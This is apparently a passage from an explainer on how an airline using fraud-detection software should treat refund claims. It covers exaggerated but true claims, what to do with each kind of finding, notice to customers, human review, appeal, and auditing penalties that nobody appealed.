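The airline also needs a rule for customers who exaggerate a true claim. Suppose a passenger with a real 38-degree fever writes that it was 40 because she fears the software won't believe her. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held that an insurer couldn't reject a valid claim because of a lie that made no difference to the claim's validity. An airline refund isn't insurance, but the same approach makes sense. If a 38-degree fever warrants the refund, she should get it.

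| What a check finds | A fair response |
|---|---|
| No evidence either way | Leave the refund in place and put no mark on the account |
| An honest mistake about the category | Correct the payment, with no penalty |
| A contradiction | Ask the customer to explain before deciding |
| Evidence of a deliberate lie that changed the outcome | Refuse or recover the refund, and consider a penalty after review |

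### Notice, human review and appeal

Before penalising a customer, the airline should tell her which statement it doubts, what evidence it has and what would settle the matter. If the notice says "You told us you were too ill to fly on 3 May, but our records show you on another flight that day", an honest customer can explain that the passenger was her sister, who has the same initials. She couldn't answer a notice that said only "Our system detected suspicious activity". The airline should send the notice by a route the customer has recently used and allow a few weeks for a reply. It shouldn't treat silence as proof of a lie. Unemployed people in Michigan lost a lot of money when the state did so.

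A staff member should then read the original messages and records before seeing the software's conclusion. The reviewer needs enough time to investigate and the authority to overrule the software. No penalty should apply until the review is over.

If a company's fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, EU data protection law lets them give their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to step in. UK law has similar safeguards. A refused $400 refund may not be significant enough to count, but a fraud marker that other companies can see might well be.

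Customers should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision, and then to an ombudsman or a small claims court where one is available. If they win, the airline should pay the refund with interest, reopen the account, and remove the accusation from its records and any database it shared them with. It should also correct the labels it uses to train its detector, or the same customer could soon be flagged again.

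The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how often the airline penalises customers wrongly. Suppose it penalises 40 customers, ten appeal and six win. At least 15% of the penalties were mistakes, but the 30 customers who didn't appeal may include honest people who gave up. An independent reviewer should re-examine a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed to find out.
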